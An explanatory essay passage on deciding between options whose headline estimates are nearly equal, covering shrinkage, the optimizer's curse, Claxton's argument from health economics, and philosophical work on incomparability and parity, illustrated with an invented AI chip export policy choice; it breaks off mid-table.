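# How to decide when the main estimates come out roughly equal

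## What a near-tie is

A near-tie is a comparison in which the gap between two estimates is small relative to the uncertainty about that gap. Near-ties come up wherever people use a single number to compare large and uncertain courses of action, such as when a charity chooses between two health programmes or a government chooses between two ways of regulating artificial intelligence (AI). This number, the option's headline estimate, is often a probability that things will go well or badly. Most people would act on headline estimates of 90% and 20% without much thought. It is much less clear what to do with estimates of 62% and 58% when either could easily move by ten points in the next month.

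Proposed ways to decide a near-tie range from always following the higher estimate to tossing a coin. Which one fits depends a good deal on why the estimates are close, and explaining this requires a few basic ideas from decision theory.

### Probability, expected value and estimates

Decision theorists often use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, which is how confident someone is that a thing will happen, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes other possible readings, such as objective chance or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. There is no series of past cases to count for an event like an AI catastrophe, so experts asked for its probability usually give a degree of belief.

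An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Philosophers and economists often speak of expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The encyclopedia's example is a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely and must decide whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet is worth 0 to the walker, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 5, and staying dry without one is worth 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected value of 5, since the outcome is the same whatever the weather. Leaving it at home has an expected value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

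The walker is given the numbers, but in practice someone has to work them out with limited time and money. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay on decision analysis, defines an option's "true" expected value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing resources. An executive with three months and $50,000 gets an estimate of that figure. Even when the true value is known, luck affects the outcome, so a policy with a true 60% chance of success can still fail. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, start from the same distinction between true values and estimates. Analysts rank options by their estimates, which contain error because no analysis is perfect.

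Part of that error is noise, meaning error that would change if another team or method produced the estimate. In a 2023 survey, for example, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, so using the mean instead of the median raises the estimate by about 11 percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5% in answer to a slightly reworded version of the question. Not all of that difference is noise, because the audience had chosen to attend and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

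Near-ties also appear within a single careful study. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. Assuming no new safeguards, they put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% (15.1% to 27.5%) for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. A funder with money to address only one of the two would learn almost nothing from the half-point gap. Even those intervals understate the uncertainty, because they reflect only the error in estimating the panel's average opinion, and the whole panel could be wrong.

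### An invented example

Suppose a government is choosing between strict limits on exports of advanced computer chips (option A) and licensed sales to approved buyers (option B). Its analysts estimate a 62% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe under A and a 58% chance under B. Each estimate has a standard error of 10 points, so about two in three such estimates land within 10 points of the true figure. The case and its numbers are invented.

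Whether this is a near-tie depends on the uncertainty about the gap. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points. A's lead of 4 points is well within that error, so the government is facing a near-tie.

The errors might not be independent, however. Much of what the analysts don't know affects both options, such as how hard it will be to keep very capable AI systems under control. If they are too pessimistic about that, they are too pessimistic about A and B alike, and the mistake cancels when they subtract one estimate from the other. Suppose that 9.8 points of each standard error come from such shared questions and 2 points from doubts about the particular policy. Each estimate still has a standard error of 10, since 9.8² + 2² is almost exactly 100, but the gap between them has a standard error of only 2.8 points, so a 4-point lead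 is larger than its standard error. Wide error bars on both estimates therefore don't prove a near-tie. What follows assumes independent errors unless stated otherwise.

Estimating each option separately can also create a near-tie, or a wrong ranking, that a direct comparison would avoid. *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* illustrates this with two analysts, Alice and Bob, who each assess one project for cutting carbon emissions. With made-up numbers, suppose Alice correctly finds that her project saves 10 million tonnes and Bob correctly finds that his saves 9 million. They then guess separately what a tonne saved is worth. Alice says $40 and Bob says $50, so her project comes out at $400 million and his at $450 million, and they pick the wrong one. If they had only asked which project saves more tonnes, they wouldn't have needed the unreliable price. The essay concedes that real options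 seldom share a step this neatly, but its advice still applies to the chip decision. One team should hold its view of AI fixed, change only the export policy, and estimate how much the chance of catastrophe changes.

That team would need to know exactly what the policy is. The Delphi experts rated every risk a second time, assuming that organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it, and their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different policies as a result. "Strict limits" and "licensed sales" are no more precise. Some of the scatter in the government's estimates could come from analysts who agree about AI but have different rules in mind.

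Comparisons of this kind arise in actual AI strategy. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, as the group recommends. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments follow the plan. The scenario also sketches a rival plan based on a halt. In the online discussion after publication, an author called the rival plan a serious proposal that "might even be better" than the recommended one.

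### Why equal probabilities need not mean equal value

Expected value depends on how much each outcome is worth as well as on the headline probability. In the umbrella example, suppose the chance of rain is still 60% and the walker ranks the outcomes in the same order, but getting wet is now worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4, and walking free and dry 8. Taking the umbrella is then worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it.

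Now suppose new studies move the estimates for both export policies to exactly 60%. Let a future without catastrophe be worth 100 and the worst catastrophe 0. Under licensed sales, the government knows who holds the chips and can cut off supply early, so a failure might be less severe and worth 30. Lost trade under strict limits subtracts 5, and running the licensing office subtracts 1.

| Option | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Value if avoided | Value if not | Cost | Expected value |
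|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strict limits | 60% | 100 | 0 | 5 | 55 |
| B: licensed sales | 60% | 100 | 30 | 1 | 71 |

The headline probabilities are equal, but the expected values are 16 points apart. With the original probabilities of 62% for A and 58% for B, B still leads by 69.6 to 57. These figures are not an argument for licensed sales, because if failure is milder under strict limits, the two values in the fourth column swap and A leads by 67 to 59.

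The severity of failure needs particular care because one word can cover very different disasters. In the Delphi study, "catastrophic" began at 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and the same level included a worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues point out that these harms may not be equally severe, and that permanent authoritarian rule across the world might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Two policies could have the same chance of "catastrophe" on that scale even if one risks a hundred times as many deaths as the other.

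It can also matter who suffers. A plain sum counts a loss to a chip maker the same as an equal loss to the public, unless the analyst has assigned them different values. The Delphi panel judged AI users and the general public most exposed to AI's risks, and gave most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers and governments. The people who choose between such policies will often not bear the worst of a mistake.

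The last difference is whether a choice can be undone. A government can lift export limits next year, but it cannot easily recover chips already sold. Limits may also have lasting effects, for instance if they push a rival into building its own chip industry. An estimate that treats each policy as permanent leaves this out.

### Four situations that look alike

The two options may still come out close after the government has counted all these things. At least four situations could produce that result, and they call for different responses.

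The options may have the same true expected value. Any way of choosing is then as good as any other, and further analysis wastes money, since even unlimited study would only confirm the tie. But two large policies are very unlikely to be exactly equal, so a government should be slow to conclude that they are.

Much more often, one option is better and the estimates are too noisy to show which. The true figures in the chip case might be 66% for A and 55% for B, or 54% and 63%, and neither pair would be surprising given standard errors of 10 points. More evidence may be worth collecting in these cases, because it could show which option is better. The existing lead is also some evidence, although it gets smaller once the analysts apply shrinkage, which means moving a noisy estimate toward what they expected beforehand.

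Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equal, a slightly improved legal career would beat the musical one, but it would not. (The encyclopedia calls this relation "incommensurable" and keeps "incomparable" for a narrower case.) Comparisons are always made in some respect. Strict limits and licensed sales can be comparable in their chance of averting catastrophe but incomparable when the government has to weigh national security against open scientific exchange. A better forecast does not help with that choice. The government has to decide what it cares about, or find a defensible way to choose without deciding that. Some philosophers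 deny that incomparability exists and attribute such cases to ignorance or to vagueness in the word "better".

Finally, the evidence may not support any precise probability. A standard error of 10 points assumes that the analysts know roughly how far off they could be, which they may not know for a new technology. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, compares this to rolling a die after seeing only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. A third of the visible faces have stars, which suggests a probability of 1/3, but the true share could be anything from 1/6 to 4/6. An expert's 25% chance of catastrophe could likewise summarise a large body of evidence, a quarter of which points to disaster, or a few scraps of evidence in the same proportion, with almost everything else unknown.

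Two figures near 50% may reflect only a lack of reasons either way. The philosopher James Joyce holds that the proper response to evenly ambiguous evidence is "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all". Elga quotes him in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, then argues the opposite. On Joyce's view, a government should work with a set of probabilities, and it needs a rule for choosing that does not depend on a single number.

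A decision can involve more than one of these at once. The government might have noisy but usable estimates of how many chips each policy would keep from a rival, no basis for estimating how the rival would respond, and ministers who cannot rank security against trade. A larger study of chip shipments would help with only the first problem.

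## Whether the higher estimate should win anyway

Suppose the options are comparable, the estimates are noisy but usable, and ministers have to choose this week. The orthodox answer is that they should take the option with the higher expected value, however small its lead. The best-known defence comes from health economics, where Claxton (1999) argued in *The irrelevance of inference* that a health service should ignore statistical significance when it decides which treatments to pay for.

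### Claxton's argument

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. When a trial found no significant difference between two treatments, health economists used to treat them as equally effective and recommend the cheaper one. Dakin and Wordsworth, in *Cost-minimisation analysis versus cost-effectiveness analysis, revisited*, explain Claxton's alternative, which is to adopt the treatment with the highest expected net benefit, meaning the value of the health it produces minus its cost. Under this approach, uncertainty should mainly guide decisions about what to research next.

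*Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* sets out most of the premises for choosing the option with the higher estimate. The service must pick one of the options now. A mistake is equally bad in either direction, and it makes no difference which treatment doctors currently use. The service must also care only about expected value, on a scale that includes everything that matters, such as side effects and cost.

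On Claxton's premises, if option A has an expected value 2 points above option B's, any method that sometimes picks B gives up 2 points each time it does. Tossing a coin gives up 1 point on average. A significance test does worse than that when B is the current policy and the evidence is thin, because it nearly always leaves B in place. The test limits the risk of switching by mistake to 5% but sets no limit on the risk of staying by mistake, and the premises give no reason to treat those two errors differently.

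Dakin and Wordsworth apply both approaches to a Scottish trial of 580 couples with unexplained infertility. Insemination produced six more live births per 100 women than waiting, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09), so the older approach would favour waiting, which was cheaper. Each extra birth cost £5,604, however, and surveys have put the value of a birth at £10,000 or more. Even at £10,000, treating 100 women costs about £34,000 and produces six extra births worth £60,000, so Claxton's rule favours insemination.

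Vickers, Van Claster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis*, give a simpler case. A statistician has to catch a train and can take either of two buses. Based on past data, the estimated chance of arriving on time is 70% with one and 67% with the other, and the difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.6). The statistician should still take the first bus, even if the gap were only half a percentage point, because the only alternative is to flip a coin, which ignores the limited evidence available.

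Vickers and colleagues also examine the consequences of insisting on statistical significance. They imagine a study of 600 men that tests a model for predicting serious prostate cancer. If doctors performed a biopsy only when the predicted risk was at least 10%, the model would spare a net 9 men in every 100 this unpleasant procedure. Its advantage over performing a biopsy on everyone just misses significance (p = 0.058), and a study would need four or five times as many patients to have a reasonable chance of confirming it. For doctors who act at a 5% risk, even 250,000 patients would be too few. Patients would go without a useful model for years while researchers tried to recruit enough participants.

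### Why the raw estimate is not the expected value

Claxton's argument concerns expected values, but the government's 62% and 58% are the results of an imperfect analysis. To turn these into expected values, the analysts have to combine each result with the prior, which is what they had reason to believe beforehand.

Suppose the analysts had expected either export policy to give about a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The usual formula, which assumes bell-shaped uncertainty, is:

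expected value = prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean)

Here w is the weight on the new estimate. It equals the prior's variance divided by the sum of that variance and the square of the estimate's standard error. In this case the prior's standard deviation and the estimate's standard error are both 10, so w is 100/(100 + 100), or one half. Each estimate moves halfway to 60, so 62 becomes 61 and 58 becomes 59.

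A's lead has shrunk from 4 points to 2. Each figure still has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so the gap between them has a standard deviation of about 10. With a gap of 2, A has about a 58% chance of being the better policy.

A direct comparison would give a much clearer answer. If most of the error affects both policies alike, as in the earlier example where the gap had a standard error of only 2.8 points, the same 4-point lead and the same prior give a probability of about 92% that A is better. That probability would be somewhat lower if the analysts had expected the two policies to perform similarly.

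Shrinkage did not change the order of the two policies because they had the same prior and equally noisy estimates. It can change the order when one estimate is noisier than the other. Suppose the 62 comes from a speculative model with a standard error of 20 points, and the 58 comes from a careful study with a standard error of 5. The weights are then 0.2 and 0.8, and the ranking depends on the prior mean.

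| Option | Raw estimate | Standard error | Weight on estimate | Expected value, prior mean 50 | Expected value, prior mean 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strict limits | 62 | 20 | 0.2 | 52.4 | 60.4 |
| B: licensed sales | 58 | 5 | 0.8 | 56.4 | 58.4 |

With a prior mean of 50, the option with the lower raw estimate comes out 4 points ahead and has about a 66% chance of being better. Picking the option with the higher raw estimate would then be a mistake by Claxton's own standard. But that option comes out ahead if the prior mean is above about 56.7, so two competent analysts with different priors could choose different policies from the same studies.

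The answer then depends on where the prior comes from. A company that has run thousands of experiments on its website can estimate a prior from their results. But Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that this kind of analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, perhaps especially when the same experiments are used both to pick a winner and to measure its effect. Their method adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, which makes the choice of prior matter less. A government has no comparable record of past AI export policies, so its analysts should report the ranking under several reasonable priors and say so if it changes.

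### The optimizer's curse

Shrinkage also corrects a bias that comes from picking the option with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the highest one is probably too high, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse. When three options are equally good and their estimates have independent errors of the same size, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard errors on average. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an excess of about 2 standard errors for 30 options. For two equally good export policies with standard errors of 10 points, the average excess would be 5.6 points.

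The excess falls as the true values of the options move further apart, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2007 correction fixed an error in the simulation. When the true values of the three options are 0.4 standard errors apart, the highest estimate is too high by 0.78 standard errors on average, where the original paper had 0.51, and the best option has the highest estimate only half the time. When they are 2 standard errors apart, the average excess is 0.21 standard errors and the best option has the highest estimate 92% of the time.

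If the two export policies are the only options and their estimates are equally noisy, the one with the higher estimate is still the better bet. In a July 2026 post, the statistician Andrew Gelman stressed that the optimizer is not making bad decisions. The mistake is to expect the chosen option to do as well as its estimate.

The excess starts to matter when the government compares the winner with an option that wasn't in the original comparison. Suppose it could also keep its present rules, which it understands well and which give a 61.5% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Strict limits look better than the present rules on the raw estimate of 62% but worse on the corrected figure of 61%. The more new policies the analysts screen, the more likely one of them is to look better than the present rules by luck.

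Large differences in reliability are a more serious problem because they can lead people to predictably choose the wrong option. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for this result. The speculative model in the table is a small example. If a government compares a well-studied policy with ten bold proposals, one of the bold proposals will probably have the highest raw estimate, even if they are no better on average.

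The right correction also depends on the decision-maker's goal. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best procedure for correcting the estimate of a winner's value differs from the best one for limiting regret. A finance ministry that needs a realistic forecast of what the chosen policy will achieve may therefore need a different adjustment from a minister who only wants to avoid picking the worse policy.

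### How fine a difference forecasts can carry

This arithmetic assumes that the difference between 62% and 58% is informative. Many people suspect that it isn't, and that an honest forecaster would just call both outcomes "likely".

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this suspicion on 888,328 forecasts from a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. They rounded the forecasts to match common verbal expressions, including some that official guidance recommends to intelligence analysts, and found that rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. Barbara Mellers, a co-author, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that rounding discards information from the most accurate and thoughtful forecasters in particular. Friedman added that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

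The study is good evidence against replacing numbers with a few vague words, but much weaker evidence that anyone can tell a 62% chance from a 58% one. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's real chance is 62%, forecasting 50% worsens the expected score by 0.12², or 0.0144, while forecasting 60% worsens it by only 0.0004. A researcher would need about 1,200 events with a 62% chance and 1,200 with a 58% chance before the expected gap in how often they happen reached two standard errors. Geopolitical tournaments can collect that many forecasts, but nobody can test forecasts of AI catastrophe this way.

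It might still help to know whether good short-term forecasters tend to take one side about the long-term risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant subject and others "superforecasters" with strong forecasting records. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's views.

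By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. They covered AI progress, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall. So the results give a government no good reason to prefer either the more optimistic or the more pessimistic group's estimate of AI risk. Thirty-eight questions is a small sample, and being right about an AI benchmark in 2024 may have little to do with being right about a catastrophe decades later.

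A 4-point lead could also go out of date. Suppose new evidence led the government's analysts to expect superhuman AI in 2028 instead of 2031. If that left less time to prepare, both export policies would be less likely to succeed, and much of the change would cancel out in the comparison. But a policy that takes several years to work would lose more than one that works immediately. If strict limits depend on a rival's stock of chips slowly falling behind, losing those three years could move them from the higher estimate to the lower one.

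### Penalising uncertainty

Medical committees regularly face near-ties, and they don't always follow Claxton. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues guidance on which treatments the health service should use. Ades, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Treatment recommendations based on network meta-analysis*, observe that its committees often recommend several treatments of similar effectiveness and generally count uncertainty against a treatment, but have no consistent rule for doing either. The committees recommend several treatments to give doctors a choice in case patients respond differently. For rare diseases, where better evidence may never become available, NICE sometimes accepts a higher price for an uncertain treatment.

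Ades and colleagues propose a rule that they call loss-adjusted expected value. An analyst first calculates each treatment's expected advantage over a reference, such as the standard treatment. The analyst then subtracts the expected loss, which is the average shortfall against the reference, counting cases in which the treatment turns out better as zero. A treatment passes if the result is zero or more. Of the treatments that pass, the committee recommends all those whose difference from the best is clinically unimportant, again after a penalty for uncertainty.

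The penalty is small when the evidence is good. If a treatment has an expected advantage of 1 unit, its adjusted value falls to half a unit when the standard deviation reaches 2.3 and below zero at 3.6.

Ades and colleagues tried the rule on 10 network meta-analyses from NICE guidelines. This method combines many trials so that researchers can compare treatments that no trial tested side by side. The analyses covered between 5 and 41 treatments each. A committee that used expected value and recommended every treatment close to the best would have recommended between 4 and 14 in each analysis. Using loss-adjusted expected value removed between zero and three of these, with a median of two, so the two approaches led to mostly the same recommendations.

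They also tested a rule from GRADE, a widely used system for assessing medical evidence. The rule advances treatments that have a high probability, such as 97.5%, of beating others by a set margin. Among treatments better than the reference, it favoured the more uncertain ones, and in 3 of the 10 analyses it left out the treatment with the highest expected value.

Rules based only on the probability of being better have a related flaw because they ignore the size of the advantage. Ades and colleagues illustrate this in the study's preprint with two treatments compared against a reference. One has an expected advantage of 1 and almost no uncertainty, while the other has an expected advantage of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The first ranks higher because it is almost certain to beat the reference and the second has a 97.7% chance, even though the second is expected to do three times as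 much good. The 58% figure in the chip example likewise gives the chance that A is better but not by how much.

Under the loss-adjusted rule, the government keeps whichever chip policy is already in force, which is odd because nothing in Claxton's argument favours the present policy. Strict limits have an expected lead of 2 points over licensed sales, with a standard deviation of 10, and the expected loss from choosing them is about 3.1 points. If licensed sales are the present policy, strict limits score 2 − 3.1, or about −1.1, so the government keeps licensed sales. If strict limits are the present policy, licensed sales are 2 points behind even before their expected loss is subtracted, so the government keeps strict limits.

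This happens because the 2-point lead already includes the possible losses. It is the expected gain of about 5.1 points in cases where A turns out better, minus the expected loss of 3.1 points in cases where it turns out worse. Subtracting the loss again gives it twice the weight of an equal gain. That may suit a doctor who thinks harming a patient with a new drug is worse than withholding a benefit. A government would need its own reason to give double weight to the harm from changing its export policy.

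Ordinary caution does not supply one in the simplest version of the chip case. If a policy either avoids catastrophe or fails to, and each result is equally good or bad under both policies, even a very cautious minister should prefer a 61% chance of avoiding it to 59%. Doubt about the percentage makes no difference. If A's true figure is equally likely to be 51% or 71%, the overall chance is still 61%. (Some philosophers would represent that doubt with a set of probabilities, which changes the argument.)

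Caution matters more when failures vary in severity, because a government may care more about avoiding the worst ones than a plain average reflects. *Positive tails and normative dogs*, a commentary on clinical guidelines, accepts that a health service's objective could include some risk aversion, but insists that the people responsible should state and agree the objective before choosing the analysis to match. On this approach, ministers who fear a particular disaster should give it a lower value in the calculation, where others can see the judgement and dispute it.

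### Whether a 58% chance is enough

A 58% chance of being right is not much better than a coin toss, and ministers may reasonably hesitate to restrict a major export industry on that basis. Dakin and Wordsworth are similarly hesitant about a medical case. In a trial, 217 children with glue ear received either a steroid nasal spray or a placebo. The spray cost £347 for each extra child cured, which would be good value if a cure is worth £1,000. But the probability that it improved the cure rate at all was 65% at best, and on a broader measure of health the children who used it did slightly worse. Dakin and Wordsworth suggest that the health service might offer such a treatment only as part of further research, if the research is worth its cost. That calculation should include the cost of adopting the treatment and perhaps later withdrawing it.

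Their hesitation makes sense because the case does not fit Claxton's premises. The service has a third option, and reversing a decision costs money. Such costs belong in the expected value, and even a small one can reverse a 2-point lead. In the earlier example, lost trade took 5 points from strict limits and the licensing office took 1 from licensed sales. If failure would be equally bad under both policies, including those costs turns a 61 to 59 lead for strict limits into a 58 to 56 lead for licensed sales.

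But if the 2-point lead remains after the analysts have counted everything, low confidence in A is no reason to choose B, because a 58% chance that A is the better policy leaves B with a 42% chance. Waiting is also a choice, since it keeps one of the two policies in force. If licensed sales were the present policy and ministers demanded 95% confidence before changing it, strict limits would need an expected lead of about 16 points. With a smaller lead, the government would keep the policy that its own analysis rated lower.

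Vickers and colleagues note that calls for further research have long served to delay curbs on tobacco and pollution. A doctor who sees a patient tomorrow can't wait for another study before deciding whether to perform a biopsy. Vickers and colleagues recommend that the doctor use the model with the highest expected value, even if the data leave a clear possibility that it does harm, and that researchers collect more data in the meantime.

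## Telling equality from incomparability

Claxton's rule requires a scale that includes everything at stake, and ministers who can't rank national security against open scientific exchange don't have one. A minor advantage, such as a cheaper licensing office, should decide between two policies that are exactly equal, but it may not settle the choice if they are incomparable. Someone will probably call the ministers' two policies "about equal" and suggest using such an advantage to decide, even though the policies may be incomparable.

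### The small-improvement test

Philosophers distinguish equality from incomparability by slightly improving one of the options. If A and B are exactly equal, anything better than A must also be better than B. So if A+, a slightly improved version of A, is not better than B, then A and B were not equal.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, notes that four quarters are worth exactly as much as a dollar bill, so adding a penny to either side makes that side worth more. By contrast, someone may find that neither a cup of tea nor a cup of coffee tastes better than the other. If a little sugar improves the tea but the sweetened tea still tastes no better than the coffee, the two drinks were not equal to begin with. Schoenfield takes the tea and coffee example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who named this reasoning the "Small Improvement Argument". The Stanford Encyclopedia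 of Philosophy traces a similar argument about preferences back to the 1950s.

Raz's choice between law and the clarinet fails the test in the same way. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) describes a similar case, in which Patricia could become an artist or a banker. Art offers her creative freedom, while banking offers financial stability and travel. Neither life seems better, and an extra $1,000 in salary would not settle her choice. For the test to work, the raise has to be large enough for Patricia to care about but small compared with the differences between the careers. An extra million dollars might well settle her choice, but that would not show whether the careers had been equal.

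Liberty and safety are harder still to put on one scale. Suppose a city council expects face-recognition cameras in its metro stations to prevent 40 assaults a year, but the cameras would record where every passenger goes. The councillors think neither installing them nor going without is better. The supplier then offers a camera that would prevent 41 assaults and record no more than the first. If the two options had been exactly equal, the council would now have to buy the cameras, but most councillors who were undecided at 40 would still be undecided at 41. They might stay undecided until the figure reached 70 or fell to 20, and the width of that range is a rough measure of how imprecisely they can weigh safety against liberty.

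### What a failed test means

Philosophers disagree about why the test fails in such cases. Some think the artist's life is better than, worse than or exactly as good as the banker's, and Patricia just doesn't know which. If they are right, more facts or more careful thought might help her, and the $1,000 should count for more than it seems to. The raise puts one career ahead if her evidence gives the two the same expected value.

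But Tarsney and colleagues ask the reader to imagine both of Patricia's possible lives in full detail, and the choice between them still seems unsettled. If she knew all those details, anything she still didn't know would have to be a fact about value itself, such as exactly how much stability a given amount of creative freedom is worth. Schoenfield doubts that there are such facts, for example about how many days of pleasant weather a mediocre piece of art is worth.

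The philosopher John Broome instead attributes these cases to vagueness in the word "better". Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help, because "bald" has no sharp boundary. In the same way, it could be neither true nor false that the artist's life is better than the banker's. This view is attractive partly because everyone already accepts that words can be vague. Broome also makes the stronger claim that vagueness and incomparability cannot coexist. The encyclopedia notes that this claim rests on a principle about comparatives to which several philosophers have offered counterexamples.

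Chang thinks two things can compare in a fourth way, besides better, worse and equal, which she calls parity. Two things are on a par if they are comparable but none of the three usual relations holds between them. Chang reserves "incomparable" for things that stand in no positive relation at all, so she would call Patricia's careers comparable. Unlike equality, parity is not transitive. Sweetened tea can be on a par with coffee, and coffee with plain tea, even though sweetened tea is better than plain.

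Chang argues that such pairs are comparable, using the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo as an example. She imagines a line of sculptors from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart, each slightly less creative than the one before. The last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable. Every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo, must therefore be comparable with Mozart.

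Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this resembles the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, but anyone who keeps reasoning this way will end up calling a single grain a heap. The objection is serious because reasoning with vague words tends to go wrong over a long series of small steps.

The council would benefit most from finding out whether it is undecided because it lacks facts. A trial in two stations could help if the councillors disagree about how many assaults the cameras would prevent. But if they would still be undecided after a perfect forecast, further study of crime would waste money. Whether they then call the difficulty vagueness or parity matters less in practice.

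### Hare's two boxes

A failed test shows that adding a small bonus to one option doesn't always make it better than the other. In *Take the Sugar* (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare asked whether the bonus should still decide the choice when nobody knows which option it is attached to.

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) gives a version with careers that works the same way. Suppose someone finds a career in law and a career in poetry incomparable, and an extra dollar wouldn't change that. A fair coin decides which career goes into which of two closed boxes. A dollar then goes into the right-hand box, whichever career it contains.

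| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | Law | Poetry |
| Right box | Poetry + $1 | Law + $1 |

The argument for taking the right-hand box is that, as far as the chooser knows, each box is equally likely to hold either career. Every reason for taking the left box is therefore also a reason for taking the right one, and the right one has a dollar in it. If law is worth x, poetry is worth y and the dollar adds d, the expected value of the left box is (x + y)/2 and that of the right box is (x + y)/2 + d. The right box has the higher expected value however law compares with poetry.

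The opposing argument starts from what the chooser would find on opening the boxes. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between law and poetry with a dollar; if tails, it is between poetry and law with a dollar. The options are incomparable either way, so the chooser knows in advance that the right box holds nothing better than the left one. Schoenfield concludes that nothing requires taking the dollar. She argues that people care about expected value because it helps them get good outcomes, so they should not have to follow it when doing so is certain not to lead to a better one.

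In Schoenfield's own example, a donor is carrying cash to one of two charities, a meals programme and an arts programme, whose benefits are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but the donor has forgotten which is which. Going east would also let the donor give a lift to a traveller with a heavy suitcase. Schoenfield holds that the donor may still go west. She grants that many people feel otherwise, and suggests that going west might reveal a flaw in the donor's character without being the wrong choice. She also disputes Hare's way of counting reasons, because one reason to go west is to help whichever charity is there, and that is not a reason to go east.

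Francis and Gustafsson reply that what people will think once they know everything is not always a good guide beforehand. Suppose one ticket pays $2 on heads and $1 on tails, and another pays the reverse. The chooser knows that one ticket will be worth more after the toss, but it would be foolish to prefer either now. Francis and Gustafsson also break the careers down into the things the chooser cares about, fulfilment and pay. Poetry is more fulfilling and law pays better. Both boxes offer the same chance of fulfilment, but the expected pay is a dollar higher in the right one.

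They add an argument that avoids comparing the two prizes directly. Suppose someone can't rank an apple against an orange, but both are better than poison in every respect. If two outcomes are equally likely, it shouldn't matter which brings the apple and which the poison, and the same goes for the orange and the poison. Now take three equally likely outcomes that bring an apple, an orange and poison, in that order. Swapping the apple with the poison gives poison, orange, apple. Swapping the poison with the orange then gives orange, poison, apple. Swapping the poison with the apple then gives orange, apple, poison. None of these swaps should matter, and together they exchange the apple and the orange. Swapping two incomparable prizes between equally likely outcomes therefore shouldn't matter either, so adding a dollar should decide the choice.

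This last argument assumes that preferences are transitive and that people can ignore any outcome in which two gambles give the same result. Both assumptions are more plausible than the claim that someone may leave the dollar behind. Even on Schoenfield's view, the chooser may take the dollar, so taking it risks nothing.

### A dominance argument against incomparability

In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (the paper's title since 2025), Tarsney and colleagues use a related puzzle to argue that incomparability doesn't exist. Suppose Ann and Ben each face a life as an artist or a banker, and the two lives are incomparable. A coin toss decides the result of each lottery.

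| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann is an artist, Ben a banker | Ann is a banker, Ben an artist |
| Lottery 2 | Both are artists, each with an extra $1,000 | Both are bankers |

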